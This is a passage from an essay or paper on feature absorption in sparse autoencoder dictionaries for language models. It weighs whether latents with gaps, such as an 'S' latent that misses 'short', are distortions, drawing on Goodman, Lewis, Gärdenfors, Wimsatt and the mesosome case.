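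According to Dorrell, if a dictionary has a general dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent still has to take in some of the labrador direction, an effect closely related to feature hedging.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports evidence from a trained network, in which Braun and colleagues examined the direction along which the activations at one site varied most. Except at the first position in the text, changing this direction had no effect on what the network did. An ordinary dictionary still used 593 latents for it, while a dictionary trained end to end, with the network's output as its target, used two. The 593 latents therefore did not correspond to anything like 593 distinctions that matter to the network.

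These results count against reading too much into a split, but they don't make every split a distortion. A mapmaker can accurately show a city as one dot or as a network of streets, depending on the scale they choose. When latent 7112 fires, we can still conclude that the token starts with a lower-case "l", even if the sparsity penalty is why capitals have their own latent. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has no general feature for L, because the loss, as well as the network, affects which latents exist.

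The weak step in the original argument is the claim that splitting produces perspectives. That claim is plausible for the letter L and for base64, where we can say what each latent covers without consulting the rest of the dictionary. But the claim that absorption is a form of splitting uses "splitting" more broadly, to mean any division, including one that puts "said" and "short" on one side and every other S-word on the other. The L and base64 examples don't show that every such division gives a true description of the network.

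In the invented counts, a person who knows the labels in the full split can assume that a feature is absent whenever its latent doesn't fire, and make no mistakes. The lower-case latent doesn't fire on 25 of the S-words, and none of them starts with a lower-case "s". With the general latent that has gaps, the same person would wrongly conclude that 14 of the 100 words don't start with S. Both dictionaries divide the same words under the same sparsity pressure, but only the one with the general latent leads to errors under the label a reader would naturally choose.

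## Whether an absorbed latent matches any concept

People can easily say what a good latent is about. "Base64", "letters in base64" and "starts with a capital L" are all usable concepts at different levels of detail, whereas "starts with S, except 'short'" looks like an accident. This suggests the criterion that a latent is a distortion if it matches no coherent concept at any level of detail. Chanin and colleagues seem to have something similar in mind when they call the latents with gaps "gerrymandered", after voting districts with contorted boundaries.

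### The latent for "short"

The absorbing latent, 1085, matches a clear concept, since it fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of a single word. Its decoder direction also contains some of the S direction, but that isn't obviously a fault, because a full description of the word "short" would include its spelling. Other latents also combine properties. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment that broke down a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Latent 1085 should therefore be labelled "the word 'short', including its spelling". Someone who labelled it "small length" would be surprised that zeroing it affects a spelling task.

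*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that absorbing latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B mostly respond to a word or a stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". About half the tokens they fire on don't start with the letter whose feature they absorb. A latent has only one decoder direction, so if that direction includes the one for H, the latent adds some of the H direction wherever it fires, including on words that start with another letter. Other latents may cancel this error, but the latent then fires for one concept (a meaning shared across languages) while its decoder fits another.

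Partial absorption causes a similar problem. In the toy experiment with varying strengths, the child's latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent feature, and no ordinary concept includes 78% of another. A criterion based only on where a latent fires can't detect this.

### Every set of words has a description

The parent latent is the harder case. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" may be an odd rule, but anyone could sort a list of words by it. *A Geometric View* defines a concept as a set of inputs, in line with what philosophers call class nominalism. On that definition, every latent exactly matches a concept, namely the set of inputs on which it fires. The criterion therefore needs some limit on which sets count as concepts, or no latent could fail it.

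We can't rule out that a latent matches a concept just because it has an exception. Karvonen and colleagues describe the result of absorption as one latent for A and another for "B except A", and ordinary language has many accepted categories of the second type. "Animal" often means any animal except a human, and "civilian" means anyone except a member of the armed forces.

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to explain induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that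 date. Goodman used the word "projectible" for predicates that we can safely extend to new cases, such as "green". According to *Conceptual Spaces* (2024), people reason with only certain "good" predicates, but there is no obvious criterion for picking them out.

We can't rule out "grue" for having a more complicated definition than "green", because which word looks complicated depends on the words a speaker starts with. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. The same is true of the S latent. If we invent the word "essic" for words that start with S other than "short", then "starts with S" means "essic, or the word 'short'".

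Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have a long record of using it in successful predictions. "Starts with S" has such a record too, thanks to dictionaries and indexes, and "essic" has none. This is why the latent is so misleading. A person who has read fifty examples on which it fires will conclude, as Goodman would advise, that it tracks "starts with S", when it actually tracks "essic". But entrenchment depends on human habits, and it might be useful for a network to group words in a way that no human language does.

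A test similar to Goodman's, but less dependent on habit, is whether some useful generalisation holds for the members that remain and fails for those left out. Leaving soldiers out of "civilian" passes this test because the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but not, in general, on soldiers. It's hard to find such a generalisation for the S latent. Gemma can give the first letter of "short" as well as of "sand" and "stone", and the only known generalisation that needs the exception is that latent 6510 fires on the remaining words.

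### Natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to base the limit on the world rather than on human practice. In the 1980s, he argued that every set of things, however mixed, has a corresponding property, but that only some properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other. Mass and charge are plausible examples of perfectly natural properties. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of perfectly natural ones have to be.

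This would count against the gapped category if "starts with S" and "short" were both basic properties of the network, because defining the category would then take both features and a negation. But the result depends on which features we take as basic. The activations in the strict toy hierarchy fit equally well with two features that never occur together. On that description, the gapped category is basic, and the full parent category needs the longer definition ("either of the two").

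Lewis's ranking therefore requires a list of the network's features, which is what researchers hoped to get from the dictionary. For Gemma, someone would have to find that list another way. Some perspectival realists would also reject Lewis's standard, because their view doesn't require natural properties.

### Convex regions and half-spaces

In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and Ai* (2022, first published in 1990), Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, blames the earlier failures on theories that start from a fixed language and state every rule of induction in it. Instead of defining concepts, he represents them as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. The space of colours, for example, has dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, states Gärdenfors's criterion as the claim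 that natural properties are convex regions of a domain.

A region is convex if every point between any two of its members also belongs to it. Green is convex, because any colour between two greens is green. "Grue" is not convex once we add a dimension for the time of examination. A green stone examined shortly before the date and a blue stone examined long after it are both grue, but the point halfway between them is a turquoise stone examined after the date, which is not grue.

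Activations already form a space, so it's tempting to apply the criterion to them directly. Unfortunately, the design of the encoder settles the result in advance. A ReLU latent fires on an activation $x$ when

$$w \cdot x + b > 0,$$

where $w$ is its encoder direction and $b$ its offset. The activations that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a half-space. If two activations both score above zero, any activation between them has a score between theirs, which is also above zero. So the region where a ReLU latent fires is always convex, as *A Geometric View* points out. JumpReLU only moves the boundary, since the score has to exceed the latent's threshold instead of zero. Latent 6510 comes from a JumpReLU dictionary, so its region is convex too, despite the gap at "short".

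In the toy model, $u$ is the parent's direction and $v$ is the child's. A latent that fires when $u \cdot x > 0.5$ fires on both $u$ and $u+v$, so it detects the parent with or without the child. A latent that fires when $(u-v) \cdot x > 0.5$ fires on $u$ but not on $u+v$, so it misses the parent when the child is present, which is the gap that absorption produces. Both regions are half-spaces and therefore convex, so convexity is no reason to prefer either.

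A TopK latent can fail the test for a reason unrelated to concepts. It fires only if its score is among the $k$ highest, so the region where it fires depends on the other latents' scores. The table gives invented scores for three latents when $k = 2$.

| Activation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Does A fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 2 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Other end | 2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
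| Halfway between | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |

Latent A has the same score throughout, yet its region isn't convex. Competition of this kind also explains many real gaps. *A Geometric View* examined tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the parent latent did not. In TopK dictionaries with $k = 20$, the parent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The half-space where the parent's score is positive therefore includes most of these gaps, and the parent fails to fire there only because other latents outrank it.

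Gärdenfors could fairly object that he meant a space of similarities between things, not a network's activation space. If we arrange words alphabetically, those that start with S form an unbroken run, and removing "short" leaves a hole between "shore" and "shot". A latent that misses "short" therefore fails the convexity test, as expected. But if we arrange the S-words from most to least common, a latent that misses only the most common one still covers an unbroken run, so it passes. We therefore have to choose the right space before we can apply the criterion.

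Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, accept that not every region in a similarity space is a natural concept. They propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed space, but what counts as optimal depends on the purpose. In the strict toy hierarchy, full absorption is optimal for reconstructing activations at the lowest sparsity penalty, so excluding it requires another purpose, such as making latents easy to learn from examples. *Conceptual Spaces* concludes that the geometric account, in its current form, can justify reasoning only by its instrumental success, and that a metaphysically robust notion of naturalness would help. Such a notion would be close to Lewis's, and applying it would require the list of features that is missing.

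### Reptiles without birds

Since none of these proposals sets a firm limit, a defender of the gapped category can look for accepted categories with the same structure. One is the traditional category of reptiles, which excludes birds. Biologists call a group monophyletic if it consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants, and paraphyletic if it leaves out some branch of those descendants. The traditional reptiles are paraphyletic because the last common ancestor of turtles, lizards, snakes and crocodiles was also an ancestor of birds.

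Biologists have argued for decades over whether such groups are legitimate. Willi Hennig, who founded cladistics, wanted classifications to contain only monophyletic groups. His followers object that the traditional reptiles aren't a complete branch of the tree of life, because birds also descend from their common ancestor. The group can also lead to bad inferences. Crocodiles have four-chambered hearts, as birds do, while lizards have three-chambered ones. A student who knew only that crocodiles are reptiles and birds are not would probably guess that a crocodile's heart is like a lizard's.

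Ernst Mayr and other defenders of traditional groups replied that a classification should record how much animals have changed as well as when their lineages separated. Birds have feathers, most can fly, and they produce their own body heat. Living reptiles in the traditional sense mostly depend on heat from their surroundings. This useful generalisation holds for the animals that remain in the group but fails for birds, the branch left out. The two sides can agree on the family tree and still disagree about what a classification is for. Formal classification now largely follows Hennig.

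The comparison shows that a category with a gap can be coherent, but it gives little support to "starts with S, except for 'short'", because the argument for leaving out birds depends on what birds are like. Nobody has found anything about the first letter of "short" that sets it apart from the first letter of "sand". The word is excluded because it has its own latent, which is why Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

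### A library catalogue with one entry per book

Libraries offer a closer parallel, since they too have had to limit the number of entries. In 1876 the American librarian Charles Ammi Cutter published an influential set of cataloguing rules, one of which was to enter a book under its own subject rather than under a broader class that includes that subject. A book about cats goes under "Cat", not under "Mammals", "Zoology" or "Domestic animals". The entries under "Mammals" therefore leave out a book about a mammal, much as the S latent doesn't fire on "short".

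Cutter's reasons for not also entering a book under its broader class resemble a sparsity penalty. He did not object in principle to a second entry, but adding one for every book would make the catalogue enormously longer, and adding one for only some books would leave the choice to each cataloguer's habits and destroy uniformity. His general headings also changed over time, as the S latent changes from one dictionary to another. Books on a topic too obscure to have a name stayed under the broader heading until the topic acquired one, and then they could move.

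Nobody would call such a catalogue distorted. Readers can learn the rule, so they don't conclude that the library has no books on cats when they find none under "Mammals". Cutter admitted that readers had to learn the rule, and he also told cataloguers to refer them from each general heading to the more specific ones, so that someone who looked under "Mammals" would be sent on to "Cat".

An absorbing dictionary lacks most of this. No one can state a rule for its exceptions without going through its latents. It also doesn't treat specific latents uniformly. *A Geometric View* measured how often a letter's parent latent fired when a more specific latent for words with that letter was firing. In TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 40, the figure was 65% at a width of about 4,000 and 41% at about 65,000. Strict use of Cutter's rule would give 0%, and double entry would give 100%. Some of the specific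 latents may not carry the letter's direction, in which case the parent latent should fire alongside them. Even so, knowing only that a word has its own latent isn't enough to tell whether the general latent will fire on it.

Related latents are also poorly linked. The S component in latent 1085 weakly links "short" to "starts with S", but readers who begin with the general latent need a link in the other direction. In the toy model, the parent latent's encoder provides one because it contains a negative amount of the child's direction, and the two encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.71. In the Gemma dictionaries, the encoder directions of parent and child latents are nearly perpendicular, so this link is weak or absent.

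Researchers could add the missing references themselves by using a probe to find the latents that carry the S direction, checking them by ablation, and listing them beside latent 6510. A reader with that list would be in much the same position as a user of Cutter's catalogue. But making such lists would require labelled examples for every concept, and people turned to sparse autoencoders partly to find concepts they had no labels for.

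### Gaps that follow a rule

If absorption is a problem because its exceptions look arbitrary, then exceptions that follow a clear rule might not be a distortion. *A Geometric View* describes two patterns that help test this.

Some latents missed letter tokens that were mostly not English. The latent for B, for example, missed Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-". No other latent had absorbed these words. For latents that fired on nearly all of a letter's tokens and on some other tokens, a probe typically identified the first letter of only 36% of the missed words, against 97% of the words on which the latent fired. The network itself seems to represent the first letter of the missed words weakly or not at all, so these words are not really gaps in the latent's coverage. A label such as "starts with B, in words whose spelling the network represents clearly" is both general and true of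 the network.

The other pattern comes from a TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents, in which the parent latent for S missed 682 S-tokens. A latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them (45%). One could describe the parent latent as covering S-words except those that start with "st", which gives predictions about words that nobody has checked. This is a much better rule than a list containing only "short".

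Even if the rule had no exceptions and everyone knew it, it would describe the dictionary and wouldn't show that the network makes the same division. A reader who wanted to find S-words would look at both latents and make no mistakes. The gap would be harmless to that reader, as the enlarged areas on a Mercator map are to people who know about the projection. But if the network represents the first letter of "stone" in the same way as that of "sand", a reader who inferred from the two latents that it treats "st" almost as a separate letter would be wrong.

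Most of the absorption in that study is less orderly than this. The typical absorbing latent was specific to a single word or stem and accounted for about 1% of the words its parent latent missed. Together, such latents accounted for 50% to 71% of the missed words, so a rule that covered them would need dozens of exceptions.

### Human concepts and the network's own

All of this assumes that the relevant concepts are ones people have, so the criterion may measure how well a latent suits human readers rather than how well it describes the network. *A Geometric View* cites an argument by Hewitt and others that machines have concepts for which people have no words. It also cites Cammarata, who thinks that a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats and cars may detect a shape they share rather than mix two concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary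 can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly.

The letter latents support the objection. For 36 dictionaries and 26 letters, *A Geometric View* looked for the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of a letter's tokens. The latent matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. In 55%, it covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens overall. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The best description seems to be "the letter near the start", a concept researchers would be unlikely to train a probe for. A mismatch with "starts with B" is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary misrepresents the network.

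Ordinary latents often fail the criterion too. A language model wrote a rule for 79% of a random sample of latents, but only 26% of the sample had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. If every latent without a good description were a distortion, most of the dictionary would be distortions, and the criterion would not distinguish absorbed latents from ordinary ones.

There is some evidence that sets with some members removed are especially hard to describe. The same study examined 120 pairs of latents that fired together far more often than chance. A written rule worked well in 31% of pairs for the tokens on which both latents fired, but in only 1% to 4% for the tokens on which only one fired. On average, the rules for this second type of set did no better than random guessing. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" is a set of the second type. But the evidence is indirect, because these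 pairs were selected for firing together, which a parent latent and its absorbing latent rarely do. The rules were also in ordinary language, so they would have failed for a concept without a human name as well.

The objection is weaker in the spelling task than in general. "Starts with S" is a human label, but whether the network represents that property at "short" doesn't depend on people's vocabulary. If Gemma handled the first letter of "short" differently from that of other S-words, then "starts with S, except 'short'" could be a real category in the network. The oddness of that category in English isn't evidence either way, so we would have to examine the network's processing to find out.

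## Agreement between dictionaries as a test

Human concepts turned out to be an unreliable guide to a network's features, so a second criterion is whether dictionaries agree with each other. If several dictionaries trained in different ways all show the same thing, it probably comes from the network and not from any one dictionary. We could then recognise a gap as a distortion if other dictionaries did not share it.

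### Independent methods and shared flaws

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gave this idea its best-known form in the early 1980s. He called something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, and he treated robustness as a sign that something is real. People trust that a table is there partly because they can both see and touch it, and sight and touch are seldom wrong in the same way.

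The argument depends on the methods' errors being independent. Suppose each of three methods would show a non-existent structure 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will show it in only 1 case out of 1,000. But if a shared flaw misleads all three together in 5% of cases, they will all show it in at least 50 cases out of 1,000, and adding a fourth method with the same flaw won't reduce that to below 50. Wimsatt warned about such illusory robustness. One of his examples was a set of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour traits because they help a whole group survive. The models looked different but mostly agreed that the effect was negligible. The biologist Michael Wade found that they shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection.

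### The bacterial mesosome

From the 1950s, electron microscopists saw folded pockets of membrane inside bacteria, which they named mesosomes. Many laboratories found them in many species, and biologists proposed roles for them in cell division and respiration. The microscopists usually fixed the cells with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide before slicing them. In the 1970s, researchers who froze bacteria quickly without fixing them found few or no mesosomes, but they found more in cells they fixed before freezing. By the mid-1980s, most microbiologists thought the preparation created the mesosomes.

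Philosophers and historians disagree about whether robustness exposed the error. Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian of science, argued that it could not have. Several techniques had shown mesosomes for years, including some early work with frozen cells, so anyone who counted agreeing methods would have accepted them. The philosopher Sylvia Culp replied that many of those results shared assumptions about preparation, and that the more independent techniques agreed that mesosomes were absent. Robert Hudson, another philosopher, doubted that agreement mattered much. He argued that microbiologists rejected mesosomes because they had reasons to think some preparation methods were more reliable than others.

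Culp and Hudson disagree about what settled the question, but neither would answer it just by counting the techniques that agree, because one first has to know how those techniques produce their images.

### Gaps in every dictionary

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. This agreement is only weak evidence that language models treat the first letters of some words as exceptions, because the dictionaries are not independent. They all have to reconstruct activations from few active latents, which is a shared flaw in Wimsatt's sense, much like the chemical fixative. A probe without this restriction detects the first letter of "short" without trouble.

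The dictionaries agree much less about where the gaps are. When Chanin and colleagues plotted absorption for each letter, the affected letters varied widely from one dictionary to the next. So the agreement test supports gaps as a general type but counts against most particular gaps. Mesosomes similarly varied in number and size with the details of fixation.

The comparison by letter isn't a clean test because the dictionaries covered 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, so some of the variation could reflect real differences between layers. It would be better to train several dictionaries on one layer, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data), and compare the words that each S latent misses. Chanin and colleagues did not compare seeds. A second dictionary would reveal the gaps in the first only if the missed words differed between seeds. Otherwise,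 the dictionaries would agree on the same mistake.

### How far dictionaries agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two dictionaries for the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed. Each had 131,000 latents, and only about 30% of them matched.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms out of a much larger number. They then prove that a dictionary too narrow to hold all the atoms will still recover the commonest ones, provided that its reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, the guarantee covers every atom for which

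$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Here $m$ is the dictionary's width and $C$ is a constant. $T(m)$ is the total share of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary, which are all those beyond the $m$ most common. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ falls and more atoms qualify. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the atoms that narrower ones found and add rarer ones.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so these results don't come from the inner layers of a language model like Gemma 2. Two latents matched if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, and a latent was persistent if it had a match in every wider dictionary. The table gives the share of latents that matched.

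| Width | Same width, new seed (Gemini) | Every larger width (Gemini) | Every larger width (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of latents at a width of 4,096 had matches at all five larger widths. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly close to zero and never above 15%. Similarity between the collections therefore can't by itself explain the agreement.

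The measured agreement is far stronger than the theorem guarantees. If the atoms' shares fall as the inverse square of their rank, the guarantee covers at most about $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, or 64 at a width of 4,096, but nearly 3,000 latents persisted. The theory predicted that many latents would recur, but it doesn't yet explain why so many did. All the dictionaries also used the same training method, so their agreement doesn't show whether other methods would produce the same latents.

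Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. A word can fall into a gap only if it has a latent of its own, and most dictionaries probably share the latents for common words. A frequent word like "said" might therefore fall into the S latent's gap in many dictionaries, while the gaps at rare words vary from one to the next. Agreement would then be least useful for the most common words.

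### A match can hide a gap

These figures depend on what counts as a match. The parent latent in the strict toy hierarchy would perfectly match a latent without gaps if the two were compared by decoder direction.

Comparing when latents fire is a better test, and Peng and colleagues did this too. They matched latents by the correlation between their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7, and about 60% of the 4,096 latents persisted for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. But two latents can also pass this threshold when one misses many of the inputs the other fires on. If one latent fires on every input that has a rare feature, and another fires equally strongly but only on a share $r$ of those inputs, their correlation is about $\sqrt{r}$. They still match when $r$ is 0.49, so the second latent could miss half of the words that start with S and still count as the same latent.

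Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore call a training method identifiable only if independent runs produce both nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Matching directions don't guarantee matching activations. They prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses different latents on some inputs.

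Suppose a dictionary has latents for $u$, for $v$ and for the two combined. It can represent $u + v$ with the first two latents or with the third alone, so the latent for $u$ can fire with one encoder and not with another, even though both use the same directions. Nelson and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that different combinations of latents give clearly different reconstructions. Their changes to the standard TopK design also made it more stable and lowered its reconstruction error.

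Greater stability would not remove absorption, however. If every run produced the same absorbed dictionary, training would be perfectly identifiable, but the "starts with S" latent would still fail to fire on "short" every time. Absorption also makes one of their assumptions easier to satisfy. The assumption requires that, for every latent, two independently chosen inputs can share that latent and no other. Accurate latents for "short" and "starts with S" can't satisfy this, because any two inputs that share the first also share the second. Full absorption removes this conflict because the two latents never fire together.

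### Parent latents that return

Peng and colleagues also predict that gaps should close in very wide dictionaries. In their example, the parent "pet" has two children, "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one latent learns a general latent that fires on every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With room for three, it can have separate latents for the parent and both children, so the general latent comes back.

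They looked for this pattern in the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of about 123,000 species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the best single latent for a category was, on average, most accurate at one of the two largest widths. In some cases, accuracy for the parent category fell before it rose as width increased. The table shows the share of words on which the best latent for "starts with A" fired in the Gemini dictionaries, grouped by the words' first two letters.

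| Width | Active latents allowed | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like absorption. At that width, a separate latent fired on 87% of "ab" words, and its direction contained a sizeable share of the general direction for A (0.36, compared with 0.85 for "ab"). The general latent's direction stayed close to that of the general latent at the largest width, with a weight of 0.92, so comparing directions would probably have matched the two latents even though one of them missed three quarters of the "ab" words.

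Width may not have closed the gaps, because the limit on active latents per text also rose, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries the same limit of 128, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit. This fits the results on language models, where absorption was lower at higher L0 and higher at greater width. So there is no reason to expect that widening a Gemma 2 dictionary without letting more latents fire would help the S latent recover "short".

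### Can an optimal dictionary hold both parent and child?

The prediction that large dictionaries recover both a parent feature and its child seems to contradict Dorrell, who proved that an optimal dictionary can't contain accurate latents for both. The two results use different definitions of optimal and different assumptions about how strong the features can be. The limits of a real encoder don't explain the disagreement, because both results leave them out.

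Dorrell's loss has an L1 penalty, so representing the same activation with less total strength always lowers the loss. Peng and colleagues penalize only reconstruction error, and their dictionaries may use up to $K$ latents on each input, where $K$ is the true number of active atoms. Using one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" therefore adds no more to their loss than using a single latent for both.

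In their theorem on hierarchies, each family has a parent and two children, and whenever the parent is present, so is exactly one of the children. The strengths of parent and child vary, and the child can be much stronger than the parent. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be these strengths. To move a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction into the child's latent, the dictionary has to lower the parent latent's strength to

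$$z_p - \delta z_c.$$

In the simplest toy experiment, the parent and child both had strength 1, so the strength needed from the parent's latent was never negative. But if the parent has strength 0.2 and the child 0.9, a share of one half gives 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.25. A latent can't have negative strength, so the reconstruction would contain too much of the parent.

The dictionary can still make the opposite change, subtracting some of the parent's direction from the child's latent and making the parent latent fire more strongly to compensate. The child's direction is then wrong, but both latents still fire on the right inputs. Absorption does the reverse to the parent latent, which keeps the right direction but fails to fire on some of the right inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees only when the latents fire, not their directions.

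Variation in strength alone would probably not prevent absorption under an L1 penalty. For a small share $\delta$, the reduction in strength is proportional to $\delta$. Reconstruction gets worse only where the parent is weaker than $\delta z_c$. As $\delta$ shrinks, such inputs become rarer and the errors on them smaller, so the average squared error scales roughly as $\delta^3$. Some absorption therefore still lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues likewise found partial absorption in their toy experiment with varying strengths.

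So both results can be true, each for its own training objective. But nobody knows $K$ for a real network, and if the limit is even slightly too low, absorption can again lower the training loss, as it did in the toy experiment with batch TopK.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, when $K$ is right and the dictionary is wide enough, the atoms form the only exact dictionary of their size. A smaller exact dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. The proof requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, which fails in a strict hierarchy because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". It therefore doesn't establish uniqueness for strict hierarchies, the one case where uniqueness would settle the dispute about gaps.

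### Translating one dictionary into another

Two maps can look different and still agree if a rule converts one into the other. If such a rule existed for dictionaries, a perspectival realist could accept their differences as harmless.

Leask and colleagues tried something close to this with a method they call stitching, which moves latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, they counted a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the narrower dictionary. Adding a novel latent usually improved the reconstruction. One latent for "make sure", for example, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which reconstructed text with that phrase unusually badly. Latents above the threshold mostly duplicated information already in the narrower dictionary, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in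 as groups, replacing the related latents there. On average, these swaps also improved the reconstruction.

Some latents in the wider dictionary resembled several in the narrower one, as if "blue" and "square" had merged into "blue square". To take such latents apart, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-dictionary described the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 2,304 new ones, using about four for each. A latent for rugby, for instance, broke down into sports, Ireland, sports leagues and words starting with R. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

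Leask and colleagues concluded that wider dictionaries combine features, whereas Peng and colleagues expect them to break combinations into atoms. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Leask's dictionaries had an L1 penalty and an L0 that never rose above 44, while Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents at larger widths. Peng and colleagues, too, describe the latents of narrower dictionaries as combinations of directions from the widest one. This translation works better for the latents' directions than for when they fire. For example, a latent that mixed several senses of "transform" contained the direction of a latent for change in general, but it didn't fire on many of the texts that activated that latent.

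Absorption defeats any rule that pairs latents one to one, but it needn't defeat translation altogether. Take the strict toy hierarchy with decoder directions of length 1. If the parent latent has strength $s_p$ and the absorbing latent $s_a$, the true strengths are

$$z_p = s_p + \frac{s_a}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_c = \frac{s_a}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Anyone who knows this rule can recover both features exactly, but some information is lost when feature strengths vary. In the toy experiment with varying strengths, the parent latent did not activate when the child feature was present and the parent feature was weak. Parent features with strengths of 0.75 and 0.70 would then look almost the same in the dictionary, and no rule could reliably tell them apart.

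In a real dictionary, someone also has to find the absorbing latents. Leask and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.4 for Gemma, so their method would probably not group latent 1085, the one for "short", with an S latent, since its similarity to the S direction is only 0.12. If someone replaced the S latent in that dictionary with one that had no gaps, the new latent and latent 1085 would both supply the S direction at "short", and the reconstruction would contain it twice. If the latent with gaps were put into a dictionary with a clean latent for "short", the reconstruction at "short" would lack the S direction. An average over all words would make such errors hard to see, but a list of the words that are reconstructed worse after a swap could show researchers where to look for gaps.

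Such a list would show that two dictionaries disagree about "short", but not which one is wrong. An exact translation doesn't show this either. The toy rule can be inverted to give $s_p = z_p - z_c$ and $s_a = \sqrt{2}\,z_c$, so each dictionary can be defined in terms of the other, just as "green" and "grue" can.

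## Dependence on the training objective as a test

On the third criterion, when two dictionaries disagree about "short", a gap is an artifact if it comes from the tool and not from the network. We can test this by keeping the network fixed, changing the training objective, and seeing whether the gap disappears. Microbiologists tested mesosomes in much the same way, by changing how they prepared the bacteria.

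### What makes a result an artifact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimental scientists sometimes use "artifact" for a result that is not a manifestation of the natural phenomena. The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen looked for a fuller definition, found no standard one, and developed their own two-part account. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from their university, Washington University in St. Louis, describes it. The first part is causal: an instrument should link the thing under study to the result in a regular way, and an artifact arises when some other process disrupts that link. The second part is pragmatic: the right link depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. These are artifacts for someone studying the anatomy of the kidney, which contains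 no sparkles, but they help a doctor find the stones.

Absorption fits both parts. In the toy model, the sparsity penalty produces a negative term in the parent latent's encoder, and that term sometimes stops the latent from firing when the parent feature is present. Whether these gaps mislead someone depends on their question. They mislead someone who wants to know which words the network represents as starting with S, but not someone studying how sparse codes compress correlated data, because the gaps are an example of that compression.

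The account also explains why perfect reconstruction doesn't rule out an artifact. Constructive empiricists think science aims only at theories that fit what people can observe, a standard they call empirical adequacy. *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, a WashU talk abstract, argues that this standard can't account for the idea of an artifact, because avoiding artifacts means seeking contact with reality. In the strict toy hierarchy, the dictionary with full absorption fits its data perfectly. If its gap is still an artifact, there must be more to get right about the activations than fitting them, and perspectival realists can accept that.

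### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the parent latent to have different encoder and decoder directions. In the toy model, forcing the two directions to be the same eliminated absorption, and each latent recovered one true feature.

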